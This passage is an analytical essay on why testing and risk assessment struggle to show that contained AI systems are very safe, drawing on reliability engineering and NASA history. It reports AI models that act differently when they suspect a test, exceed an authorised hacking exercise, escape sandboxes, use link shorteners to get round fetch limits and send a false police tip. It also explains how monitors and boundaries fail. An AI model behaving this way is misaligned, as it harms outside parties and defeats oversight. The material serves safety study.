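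John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Shared mistakes are one reason, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that versions can fail together even when the teams that wrote them have nothing in common, because some inputs are hard for everybody. For example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each of two versions fails on a random tenth of those, and neither fails on anything else. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If these failures were independent, both versions would fail together on one input in a million, but they actually do so on one in 10,000.

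Testing is unlikely to reveal such a dependence at the levels that matter. If joint failures occur once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably produce none, and engineers may then conclude that the versions are independent. In Butler and Finelli's example, assuming independence would make the system appear about 300 times safer than it is.

Systems that receive few inputs are an exception if engineers can test them much faster than inputs arrive in use. If a program gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing would be enough. A simple shutdown mechanism might qualify, but an AI agent that works on each task for hours would not, because a realistic test takes as long as the task.

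### How much the answer depends on prior belief

The 3/*n* limit doesn't give the probability that a system is safe. For that an observer needs a *prior*, which is a belief about the failure rate before the test, and updates it using Bayes' theorem. Littlewood and Strigini start with an observer who considers every failure rate equally likely. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability of a further *t* clean hours is

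*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another million is 0.1%. A 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours requires a billion failure-free hours first. This observer is also 95% sure that the failure rate is below 3/*t*₀, so the two approaches give the same bound.

Most observers know something in advance. Their prior can take the form of two numbers, *a* and *b*, which work roughly like a memory of *a* failures in *b* hours of earlier testing. The formula becomes

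((*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*))ᵃ

The table applies it to a test of 1,000 hours without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini chose the priors in the last two rows so that, after the test, the observer puts the chance of another million hours without a failure at 50%.

| Prior belief | Chance of a million clean hours before the test | Chance of a million more after 1,000 clean hours |
|---|---|---|
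| Every failure rate equally likely | Not defined | 0.1% |
| As if one failure in 1,000 hours (*a* = 1, *b* = 1,000) | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| *a* = 0.11, *b* = 837 | 45.8% | 50% |
| *a* = 0.5, *b* = 332,333 | 49.9% | 50% |

After the same 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, one observer gives a system a 0.2% chance of lasting a million hours and another gives it 50%. Nearly all of that difference existed before the test began. A test this short can convince someone that the system will probably last a million hours only if they almost believed it already.

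A strong prior therefore needs its own evidence, such as the record of similar systems or grounds, perhaps a proof, for believing that the system has no faults at all. An AI company's low estimate of catastrophic risk after a few months of testing without failures rests mainly on this kind of evidence, so critics who start from a different prior can accept every test result and still reject the estimate.

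### Twenty years later

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier paper and found its basic message still valid. Requirements had become even stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was required to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million for an earlier plant, Sizewell B.

Computers had become fast enough to simulate very long tests. After enough simulated hours, the main doubt becomes whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the results can recognise a wrong answer. They also said that others had misread the 1993 paper as setting a universal limit, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They argued that the failure rate anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence, and they now wanted every claimed rate to come with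 a stated confidence that it is true.

Littlewood and Strigini thought that if a calculation shows little reason for confidence before a system goes into use, regulators and the public ought to know. They disagreed with some experts they respected, who opposed putting any probability on design faults because they thought it wasted effort and tempted engineers to fool themselves. They also disagreed with others who used the impossibility of showing a failure probability of one in a billion to defend the aviation industry's software standard, which asks for good practice and sets no failure rate for software. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini had paraphrased the standard as requiring a very low failure probability and then accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification".

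They had also suggested designing the surrounding system so that its software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. British nuclear guidelines did this by not letting designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add separate protection. The equivalent for AI containment would be to rely little on a model's good behaviour and mainly on simple barriers outside it, which are also easier to test.

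### When the tested system isn't the one in use

The 3/*n* limit applies only if people test the same system they will later rely on, under the same conditions, and recognise every failure. Flight software roughly meets these requirements as long as nobody changes it. An AI that is updated, or that can tell when it is being tested, may meet none of them.

After an update, the old record is still some evidence about the developer. Littlewood and Strigini consider a method that has produced *n* successful products in a row. If an observer starts with no opinion about the method, the probability that the next product succeeds is

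(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

A company whose last ten models all proved safe would have an 11 in 12 chance that the next one is safe too, a risk of about 8%. Littlewood and Strigini call their assumptions probably optimistic, because the new product may differ from the old ones in some way that matters. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models' abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Repeating the tests after each change avoids relying on the old record, but *n* then restarts at zero for each version.

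### Models that suspect a test

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests leading models before their release. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, reports findings from those tests, including one about a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs of one test.

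A model can consider this and still behave exactly as it would have anyway, so those 96% of results may still be valid, but only if we assume that its behaviour didn't change. In the worst case, only the other 4% of runs would count as trials of ordinary behaviour. A thousand clean runs would then count as only 40, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 0.3% to 7.5%.

A calculation with Bayes' theorem shows the same problem. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous but behaves well whenever it suspects a test. If it suspects every test, a safe model and a dangerous one produce identical records, so the observer should stay at 10% even after a million clean tests. If the dangerous model slips up once in 1,000 tests on average, 1,000 clean tests lower the 10% to about 4%, and 5,000 lower it to below 0.1%. The result depends on how often a dangerous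 model would slip up, which cannot be determined from a clean record.

Some evidence suggests that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses an Anthropic audit in which investigators used tools that read a model's internal states. The investigators linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction, so readers can't tell how far to correct the results.

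Awareness can also make behaviour worse. In July 2026, AISI gave an earlier model, Mythos 5, a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

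Nine failures in 43 runs put the failure rate between about one in ten and one in three, so a short test that produces failures can be very informative. But the estimate applies only to the conditions of the test, in which the testers had left internet access on and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thought it was in a simulation. That seems right, because a developer who excuses failures because the model suspected a test can't also take full credit for the passes. Newer models behaved better in this kind of test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or greater awareness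 of being tested. Pass rates alone can't settle that dispute, since either cause would raise them.

### Failures that nobody notices

If reviewers recognise only a fraction *d* of failures, the limit becomes 3/(*d* × *n*), so missing half of the failures doubles the limit. If reviewers miss every failure of some kind, testing puts no limit on the rate of that kind of failure.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a failure that went unnoticed for about seven months. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real outside systems on four occasions. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have had internet access, and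 announced them on July 30. The search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. Those transcripts contained the fourth incident, which dated from January, so until August a count of known failures in them would have been zero.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as serious. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The 9.2 million figure is a better guide to *n*, the number of trials. Using 481 million would be a mistake, because in most of those transcripts the model probably had no internet access and so no opportunity to break into an outside system.

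Recognising failures may be getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from AISI, finds that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI are weakening, some faster than expected.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

A test can show more if it records how close each trial came to failing. Language models assign a probability to every possible next word, so researchers can calculate how likely a model is to write a particular harmful sentence, even if it has never done so.

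Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to predict failures in large-scale use from small tests. For each question put to a model, they measured what they call its *elicitation probability*, the chance that the answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then looked at the worst questions. If *p* is the elicitation probability that only one question in *n* exceeds, they found that

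−log(−log *p*)

rises roughly in a straight line as log *n* increases. They fitted the line to the ten worst questions in a test and extended it to larger numbers.

Suppose that one question in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight-line trend holds, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in the number of questions. The worst question in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. A developer who had seen no harmful answers in 1,000 questions would have good reason to expect some after release.

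Most of the experiments tested whether Claude models would give instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 questions to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 questions to predict the highest among 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

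The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions that offered a model the chance to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Copying itself is close to the escape that an operator of a self-improving system worries about. But a model's answers to such questions may be a poor guide to what it does with real tools.

For rare failures, a forecast within a factor of ten can be far more useful than the 3/*n* limit, which after 900 clean trials is one in 300. But the forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many questions as the tests, and deployed models handle billions. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, but haven't checked this. They also assumed that questions in use resemble the test questions, and left changes in the questions to later research. They suggest applying the method to live use too, so that a developer could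 see the highest elicitation probability rising and intervene before the first failure.

The approach depends on serious failures following the same trend as milder ones. If a model behaves perfectly until it sees one particular signal, its ordinary near misses don't help predict how it will respond to that signal.

### Looking inside the network

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, proposes in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* to estimate the chance of a catastrophe without finding any input that causes one. The method is to study how the network computes its output. Suppose an action is catastrophic only if 20 internal signals are all unusually strong, and each is strong one time in 100. If the signals are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too small to measure by testing.

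Like any fault tree, that figure depends heavily on independence. If a single cause makes all 20 signals strong one time in a million, the true probability is at least one in a million. The researchers give an example where their method fails. A network computes a complicated yes-or-no value, computes it again and checks whether the two match. They always match, but a layer-by-layer analysis doesn't track where the first value came from, so it estimates a 50% chance of a match. The researchers consider their layer-by-layer method fundamentally flawed for this reason, and hope to model the whole network at once.

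In their experiments, the approach had not beaten *importance sampling*, which tests the inputs most likely to cause failures and then corrects for how rare those inputs are. If one input in a million is of a risky type, and the model fails on one in 1,000 of those, then failures of that type occur on one input in a billion overall. A tester can estimate that rate with a few thousand trials on the risky type alone. The technique works only if the tester knows which inputs are risky. In related work in 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated how often a language model produces one particular *token* (a word or piece of a word), a rare event that is well defined but very different from a plan to escape.

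The centre thinks a rough estimate of the rate would be enough if it were good enough to distinguish a truly safe model from one that only pretends to be safe. A model that pretends should occasionally misjudge whether it is being tested, so its chance of causing a catastrophe should be much higher than the safe model's, even if both are tiny. Such an estimate would help with models that pretend, for which a clean test record is least informative.

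Even if the mathematics works, two obstacles remain. Testing requires a detector that recognises catastrophic actions, and a more capable model might take some that the detector always misses. The model might also act catastrophically only after an event that the testers can't reproduce, such as being shown the solution to a code that nobody has yet broken. To include that event in the estimate, the testers would need to know what information the model has about its future.

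### Why driverless cars are easier to measure

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. It can measure this because it has crashes to count. If its cars drove 270 million miles and had one injury crash per million miles, there would be about 270 crashes, and chance alone would rarely move that count by more than about 12%.

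The same mileage is much weaker evidence about the rarest harms. If a type of crash had never occurred in 270 million miles, the 3/*n* limit would be one in 90 million miles. The United States has a little more than one road death per 100 million miles driven, so even zero deaths would barely show that the cars were as safe as the average human driver.

Waymo also updates its software, so its mileage covers more than one version. But when small failures are frequent, a bad update soon shows up in the data. If a new version tripled a rate of one injury crash per million miles, Waymo would have about 15 crashes in five million miles instead of five. Other people usually notice an injury crash, and the company can fix the cause and keep operating.

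In AI containment, the closest equivalent to a minor car crash may be an action that a safeguard blocks. Anthropic's screen blocked 21,000 actions in August, which is plenty to measure how often it intervenes. Long experience with cars links the number of minor crashes to the number of deaths, but nobody has a comparable ratio between blocked actions and escapes. A system that carefully hid a serious attempt might also have very few actions blocked.

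## Failure modes missing from the list

A test of a whole system can expose failures that nobody predicted, as long as someone notices them. A PRA can't do this, because it adds up only the failure modes on the assessor's list. Write *L* for the event that a listed failure causes the harm and *U* for the event that an unlisted one does. Then

P(harm) = P(*L*) + P(*U* but not *L*)

The last term is never negative, so a PRA total without a separate allowance for it is a lower bound on the risk, even if every probability in the assessment is right.

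In the hypothetical case of agents that try to copy themselves out, three independent safeguards gave an estimated rate of one escape in 500,000 years. If the assessor overlooked a route by which agents escape once in 1,000 years, the true rate is about one escape in 998 years. Making the three listed safeguards a hundred times better would hardly change that rate.

Readers can easily miss this limit in a published assessment. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Three days later, the company amended some passages to say that they covered risks from failure modes similar to those it had identified in that model, "not all future alignment risks".

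### Unknown odds and unknown events

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described a kind of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but can't give them probabilities. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that advanced AI poses a worse problem, because nobody can list all the possible events. They compare AI with medicines. A regulator may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like, how to test for it and what it costs. It took more than a century to build the vocabulary, tests and reporting systems needed to count side effects.

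Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined and those nobody has imagined. They hold that probabilities lose much of their meaning when nobody can specify the set of outcomes. That is true of any particular unimagined event but goes too far for all of them together. "A failure that isn't on this list" is a clearly defined event, and investigators can check after an accident whether it happened. If similar lists have a track record, an assessor can use it to estimate how much risk a list leaves out without describing any of the missing failures.

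Their own remedy is to lengthen the list. One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates its probability and cost, and the process repeats with a new story. The method is modelled on an American terrorism insurance programme that asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the time, the wind and the amount of radioactive caesium, although no such attack had ever happened. The method is meant to counter what Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

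In the basic version of Carpenter and colleagues' mathematical model, events move only from unimagined to imagined to observed, and nobody forgets anything. Each story therefore shrinks the unimagined set. But the number of stories written doesn't show how many events remain unimagined, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that their process can't remove the ambiguity. A system that gains new abilities could also create unimagined failures faster than the writers think of them.

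### The Space Shuttle

NASA flew the space shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two crews, about one for every 68 flights. The programme is an unusually useful example because NASA later recalculated the risk of its early flights using what it had learned since.

After NASA lost its first shuttle, Challenger, in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman compared the agency's internal risk estimates in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle near 1 in 100. Managers put it at 1 in 100,000, or one expected loss in 300 years of daily launches. The range safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights failed, or about 1 in 25. Officials replied that the shuttle carried people, so its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was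 close to 1 or that it ought to be.

Harry Jones traces this confidence to the 1960s in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*. A NASA assessment had given the Apollo moon programme less than a 5% chance of success. The agency's head feared that such numbers could do "irreparable harm" and stopped the work. NASA still had to assess the shuttle's risk, because the shuttle was due to launch a probe carrying plutonium. The first study found that solid-fuel boosters had failed about once in 40 launches. NASA replaced that figure with 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, based on "engineering judgment".

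Challenger broke up because hot gas leaked past a rubber seal, called an O-ring, in one of its boosters. Columbia was destroyed in 2003 after a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and punctured a wing. Engineers knew that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the craft, but NASA badly underestimated the danger. A risk total can therefore effectively omit a failure mode that is on the list, if the probability assigned to it is close to zero.

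According to a 2011 newspaper story on collectSPACE, a space history website, the later recalculation put the chance of disaster at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, the last of which was Challenger's fatal flight. Those figures may be somewhat too high, because they imply only a 7% chance that the first 24 flights would all return safely, as they did. But even compared with the shuttle's overall record, the managers' figure was wrong by a factor of more than a thousand.

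*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk hardly improved over those 25 flights. It dropped in steps, mostly after an accident had shown NASA what was causing it. It also rose after a federal directive led NASA to stop using Freon to apply the foam. The change made a neglected failure mode worse. Far more debris hit the shuttle from a flight in December 1998 onward, and the recalculated risk went up by about 80%. Yet in the same year, an unpublished NASA analysis put the risk at 1 in 234, the lowest figure from any of the agency's own assessments.

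### A margin for what the assessment leaves out

Feynman made a separate allowance for surprises when he estimated the reliability of the shuttle's main engines. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and failed seriously perhaps 16 times, with 13 failures in the first half of that time and three in the second. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for 500 seconds per mission, so this meant one surprise per 500 missions for each engine. He said the risk from known but unsolved problems had to be added to that.

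NASA's later method multiplies instead. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, point out that NASA routinely demanded reserves for cost, schedule and weight but none for safety. An assessment could scrape under the limit and pass. They looked for a factor *K* such that

total risk at first = *K* × risk from known causes

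For the shuttle, they started with the late assessment that accounted for both accidents, then lowered the probabilities of booster failure and debris damage to their values after NASA had dealt with those problems. The result stands in for what a good assessor would have calculated before Challenger. This assumes that an assessor in 1985 would have considered booster failure as unlikely as one who had seen the redesign, which seems plausible given what NASA believed at the time. The total risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times as high as this estimate.

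Most early rockets had no probabilistic risk assessment, so the comparison for those was between the failure rate of the first launches and the later trend. For nuclear power, the comparison was between the 1975 reactor study's estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years and the actual record of three core-melt accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, if Fukushima counts as a single accident. Two of the three involved causes that the study had left out or that were beyond the risk analysis of the time.

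| System | Early risk divided by risk from known causes | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Delta rocket | About 1 | Built from an older rocket whose flaws had already shown up |
| Atlas rocket | About 3 | New design, some time pressure |
| Space Shuttle before Challenger | About 5 | Much new engineering, tight schedule |
| Nuclear reactors | 4 to 10 | The higher figure covers only the early decades |
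| Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets | About 10 | New design, extreme time pressure |

Benjamin and colleagues drew up guidelines from these cases. A system that has flown at least 125 times, with a risk that has levelled off, needs no margin for unknown and underestimated risks. For a complex new system built in a hurry, these risks typically add four times the known risk, and in the worst conditions nine times. If NASA had applied the typical margin to its limit of 1 in 270 for space station crews, a contractor's calculated risk would have had to be 1 in 1,350 or less.

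A company racing to build self-improving AI fits the description of the worst conditions rather well, which include extreme time pressure, new technology, and designs scaled up well beyond what their makers understand. The guidelines don't justify simply multiplying an AI risk estimate by ten, though, because they apply only if the known risk comes from a full assessment that agrees with the record of similar systems in long use, and no AI system has such a record.

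Multiplying also assumes that unlisted risk shrinks along with listed risk. Benjamin and colleagues defend this by noting that fixes often protect against more than the accident that prompted them. After Columbia, NASA photographed the shuttle's surface in orbit, which would also reveal damage from meteoroids. They concede that the argument fails for a narrow fix. Suppose an AI operator has a listed risk of 1 in 10,000 per year and an unlisted risk four times as high, for a total of 1 in 2,000. The operator then blocks the main listed routes and cuts the listed risk by a factor of 100. With a fixed multiplier of five, the total appears to fall to 1 in 200,000. If the new barriers do nothing about unlisted routes, the total is still about 1 in 2,500. Feynman's kind of allowance, a fixed amount added at the end, would not have shrunk with the listed risk.

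Margins are largest when a system is new. Cross and Vesely's *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* explains that new rockets fail much more often than their assessments predict because a PRA typically describes a mature vehicle, after testing and flight have removed many early faults. A self-improving AI keeps producing new systems. Each successor might inherit enough from its predecessor that most of its flaws have already been found, like a Delta rocket, or differ too much for that, like an Atlas. The operator has to judge which is the case before the successor has a track record.

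### Estimating the chance of something new

I. J. Good, who described self-improving machines in 1965, had earlier published a way to estimate how much a list is missing from the list itself. He credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on breaking German codes. The Good-Turing estimate needs a record of incidents sorted by kind. If *N* is the number of incidents and *N*₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once, then

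chance that the next incident is of a new kind ≈ *N*₁ / *N*

If an operator has recorded 1,000 incidents, and 30 of them are the only example of their kind, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 30/1,000, or 3%. This estimate comes from removing each incident from the record in turn and checking whether its kind appears among the other 999. It does for 970 incidents. The other 30, or 3%, would have been new to someone who had seen only the rest of the record.

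The method doesn't describe the new kind of incident or measure how bad it will be. Its result also depends on how finely people sort incidents. An operator who groups all stolen passwords as one kind will have fewer one-offs than an operator who separates them by how they were stolen.

A bigger problem for self-improving AI is that the method assumes the next incident comes from the same source as the last thousand. Imagine that an operator replaces the system with a successor, and a tenth of the successor's incidents involve abilities that the old system lacked. All of those are new kinds. If the rest follow the old pattern, the chance that the next incident is new rises from 3% to

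0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 100% = 12.7%

No one could have derived the figure of one tenth from the old record. The old 3% would be even less accurate after a larger change in abilities.

Repairs also distort the estimate, though less seriously. If the operator fixes the kinds of incident that made up 900 of every 1,000, about 100 remain, and 30 of those are of new kinds. The share of new kinds rises from 3% to 30%, even though the number of such incidents hasn't changed. An operator who knows what the repairs removed can correct for this, provided the repairs don't introduce new kinds of incident.

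Anthropic's 21,000 blocked actions would make a large enough record for an estimate if someone sorted them by kind. But the record would omit any kind of dangerous action that the screen doesn't detect. It would also omit any failure so bad that nobody is left to record it, so the estimate can't be used to predict how often irrecoverable failures will happen.

### Starting from unsafe actions

Assessors can also look for missing failures more systematically with Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed. STPA treats an accident as a loss of control and starts from commands instead of broken parts. A *controller*, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, gives commands to a process and receives feedback about its state. The controller can give a disastrous command even when every component works perfectly, for example because the feedback is late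 or misleading.

*From Silos to Systems* (2024) summarises the early steps. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them and the boundary of the system. They draw a diagram of who controls what. Then, for every command, they ask when giving, withholding or mistiming it would be hazardous. They record each answer as an *unsafe control action*, specifying the controller, the command, how it goes wrong, the circumstances and the resulting hazard. Finally, they work out what could lead to each unsafe control action.

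For the agents that copy themselves to outside computers, one entry might read "The night operator (controller) does not (type) cut the power (command) while an agent is copying itself to an outside computer (circumstances), so a copy escapes (hazard)." In another entry, the operator restores the power before anyone has looked for hidden copies. A fault tree that contains only "the power switch jams" and "the operator is too late" would miss the second entry, because there the switch works and the operator cuts the power in time.

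In Vaid's experiments, some agents cheated after reading a cheating program that an AI reviewer had already rejected. An STPA analyst would record the unsafe control action as rejecting the program but leaving it visible to agents.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies the method to the risk that people lose control of AI. It derives a requirement that safeguards and oversight match or exceed the model's actual capabilities "at all times". A self-improving system can violate this requirement without any fault, for example if the model improves overnight and the operators are still using the previous day's safeguards in the morning. Most fault trees don't account for this because nothing has broken.

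Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied STPA to a published sketch of an argument that a company could safely use an AI agent it doesn't trust. The analysis found causes of hazards that a less structured review might miss. Mylius recommends using STPA to check the coverage of existing methods, and thinks language models could take over more of the analysis from human experts. Mylius also found that none of the leading AI companies described a structured way of identifying hazards in any detail. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

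STPA usually produces safety requirements, and it doesn't assign probabilities. For example, an analysis might identify a design weakness that leads the operator to restore the power too early because the screen shows no active agents. The resulting requirement could be that nobody restores the power until a search for copies is complete. Testers can count how often a switch jams, say once in 400 attempts, but the likelihood of this scenario depends on the operator, the screen and the agents together. An assessor could add it to an event tree, but would have to guess its probability. A company could therefore use STPA to make its system safer and still be unable to show that it meets a risk target.

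The method also depends on the diagram being complete. Analysts examine the controllers and connections they have drawn, and an agent may find a connection they left out.

### A system that searches for gaps

An AI agent that meets an obstacle may try one way around it after another, even if it only wants to finish its task and not to escape. Corrosion and other physical causes of failure don't search for weak points like this. Repeated attempts make rare failures more likely. If one in a million possible ways of doing a task passes through a gap in the safeguards, an agent that tries only one method per task will find the gap about once in a million tasks, while an agent that tries 1,000 different methods per task will find it about once in 1,000 tasks. An agent that can work out where gaps are likely to be needs fewer attempts.

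Wisakanto and colleagues argue that ordinary failure-rate calculations are not enough for AI, partly because a standard event tree leaves out the failure paths that the system itself discovers, which can change over time. They recommend an ample buffer for failures that nobody has foreseen. Its size would have to depend on the system's abilities, because a more persistent successor will find gaps that did not show up in its predecessor's record.

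Anthropic published some examples in October 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models on real websites and servers:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form that it should not have submitted.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
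- It used link-shortening services to get round limits in its fetch tool, the program that retrieves web pages for it.

Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state or local government agencies. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a police department a homicide tip that began, "I may have information regarding this case." Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effects and were much less serious than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier.

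These four kinds of behaviour support the argument about searching to different degrees. Submitting a false tip is a misuse of a form the agent could access, and a designer could have listed it in advance. The use of link shorteners is better evidence. A shortener replaces a web address with a short one that forwards to it, so the agent used an ordinary public service to defeat a limit that was apparently still working as designed. Security engineers have long known that forwarding can defeat address filters, so this failure is closer to the O-rings than to something nobody could have imagined. Anticipating it still required connecting a familiar trick to this particular tool, and the model made that connection before anyone else did.

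In a more serious case in July, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and then broke into the AI company Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported. An assessor could not have listed that specific vulnerability in advance. They could have listed "the models exploit some unknown flaw in the test environment", but would have had little basis for giving it a probability.

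Defenders can use the same ability. An operator can have thousands of agents attack the containment before the real system runs inside it, and add every gap they find to the list. Boiler designers have no such help. But if the successor is more capable than the agents that tested its containment, it may find gaps that they couldn't. The operator also has to trust the agents to report everything they find, including gaps that they or their successors could use.

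### Limits on effects

A common reply is that containment doesn't need a complete list of failure modes. If a system can't affect anything outside a sealed computer, it doesn't matter whether anyone foresaw how it would misbehave. The operator has to understand one boundary instead of everything that could happen inside it.

The reply has a good precedent in nuclear power. At Three Mile Island, poor control-room instruments were a main reason a fault turned into a melted core. The 1975 reactor study had left them out of its estimate of the chance of losing emergency cooling. The thick concrete building around the reactor still held in nearly all of the radioactive material, and its designers did not need to foresee the instruments' part in the accident for it to do so.

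In probabilities, the argument looks like this. If harm can occur only when the boundary fails, then

P(harm) ≤ P(boundary fails)

If the boundary fails at most once in 1,000 years, harm occurs no more often than that, however badly the system behaves. That is an upper limit, whereas a PRA total without an allowance for unlisted failures is a lower estimate. The upper limit is much more useful to a developer who has to meet a risk target.

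The boundary also has unlisted failure modes, which belong in P(boundary fails). In August 2026, Anthropic searched transcripts of recent internal tests for escapes. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports no case in which a model broke through the boundary of the company's own sandbox, the sealed environment in which it runs tests. The search did find that models had used several mistakes in how people had configured sandboxes, but without compromising any outside system. A well-designed boundary can still have a hole because someone set it up wrongly, as happened in the earlier break-ins. OpenAI's case shows that a correctly configured boundary can also fail if the software contains a flaw that only the model has found.

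An operator can reduce these risks by checking for effects as well as causes. Anthropic built an automatic detector for when a model tries to break out or unexpectedly gains internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A check for unexpected internet access can work however the model got it, so it covers routes that nobody listed. It can't help if the model reaches the outside in a way that the detector doesn't detect as access.

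Stricter limits cover more of the unlisted failures but also rule out more useful work. After the October cases, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports. A model without live web access can't send the police a false tip, and it can't do other things on real websites that nobody has thought of yet. But the cases came from internal use as well as evaluations, and an agent whose job is to work on the web can't do it behind a closed boundary. For such an agent the limit on risk needs another term:

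P(harm) ≤ P(boundary fails) + P(harm through a permitted channel)

The second term brings back the problem of the incomplete list, because the operator must now ask what could go wrong with every action the boundary allows.

A self-improving system always has at least one permitted channel, since the code for its successor has to leave the system that wrote it. Blocking that code stops the improvement, while letting it through also lets through any flaw that the reviewers miss. The operator can require the successor to run inside the boundary too, so that such a flaw does no harm outside as long as the boundary holds. But the boundary then has to hold against a system that may be better at finding gaps than the one the operator designed it for.

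## The chance that the risk assessment is wrong

An assessment can list every failure mode and still be wrong, because its authors can misunderstand the system or make a mistake in the arithmetic. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much this matters when the calculated risk is tiny. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the event that the assessment is sound. Assessors calculate P(*X* given *A*), but the probability that people need is

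P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose assessors calculate a one-in-a-billion risk that a contained AI system causes a disaster. They put the chance of a serious flaw in their argument at one in 1,000, and the risk if there is a flaw at 1%. The total is

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.01 × 0.001) ≈ 0.00001

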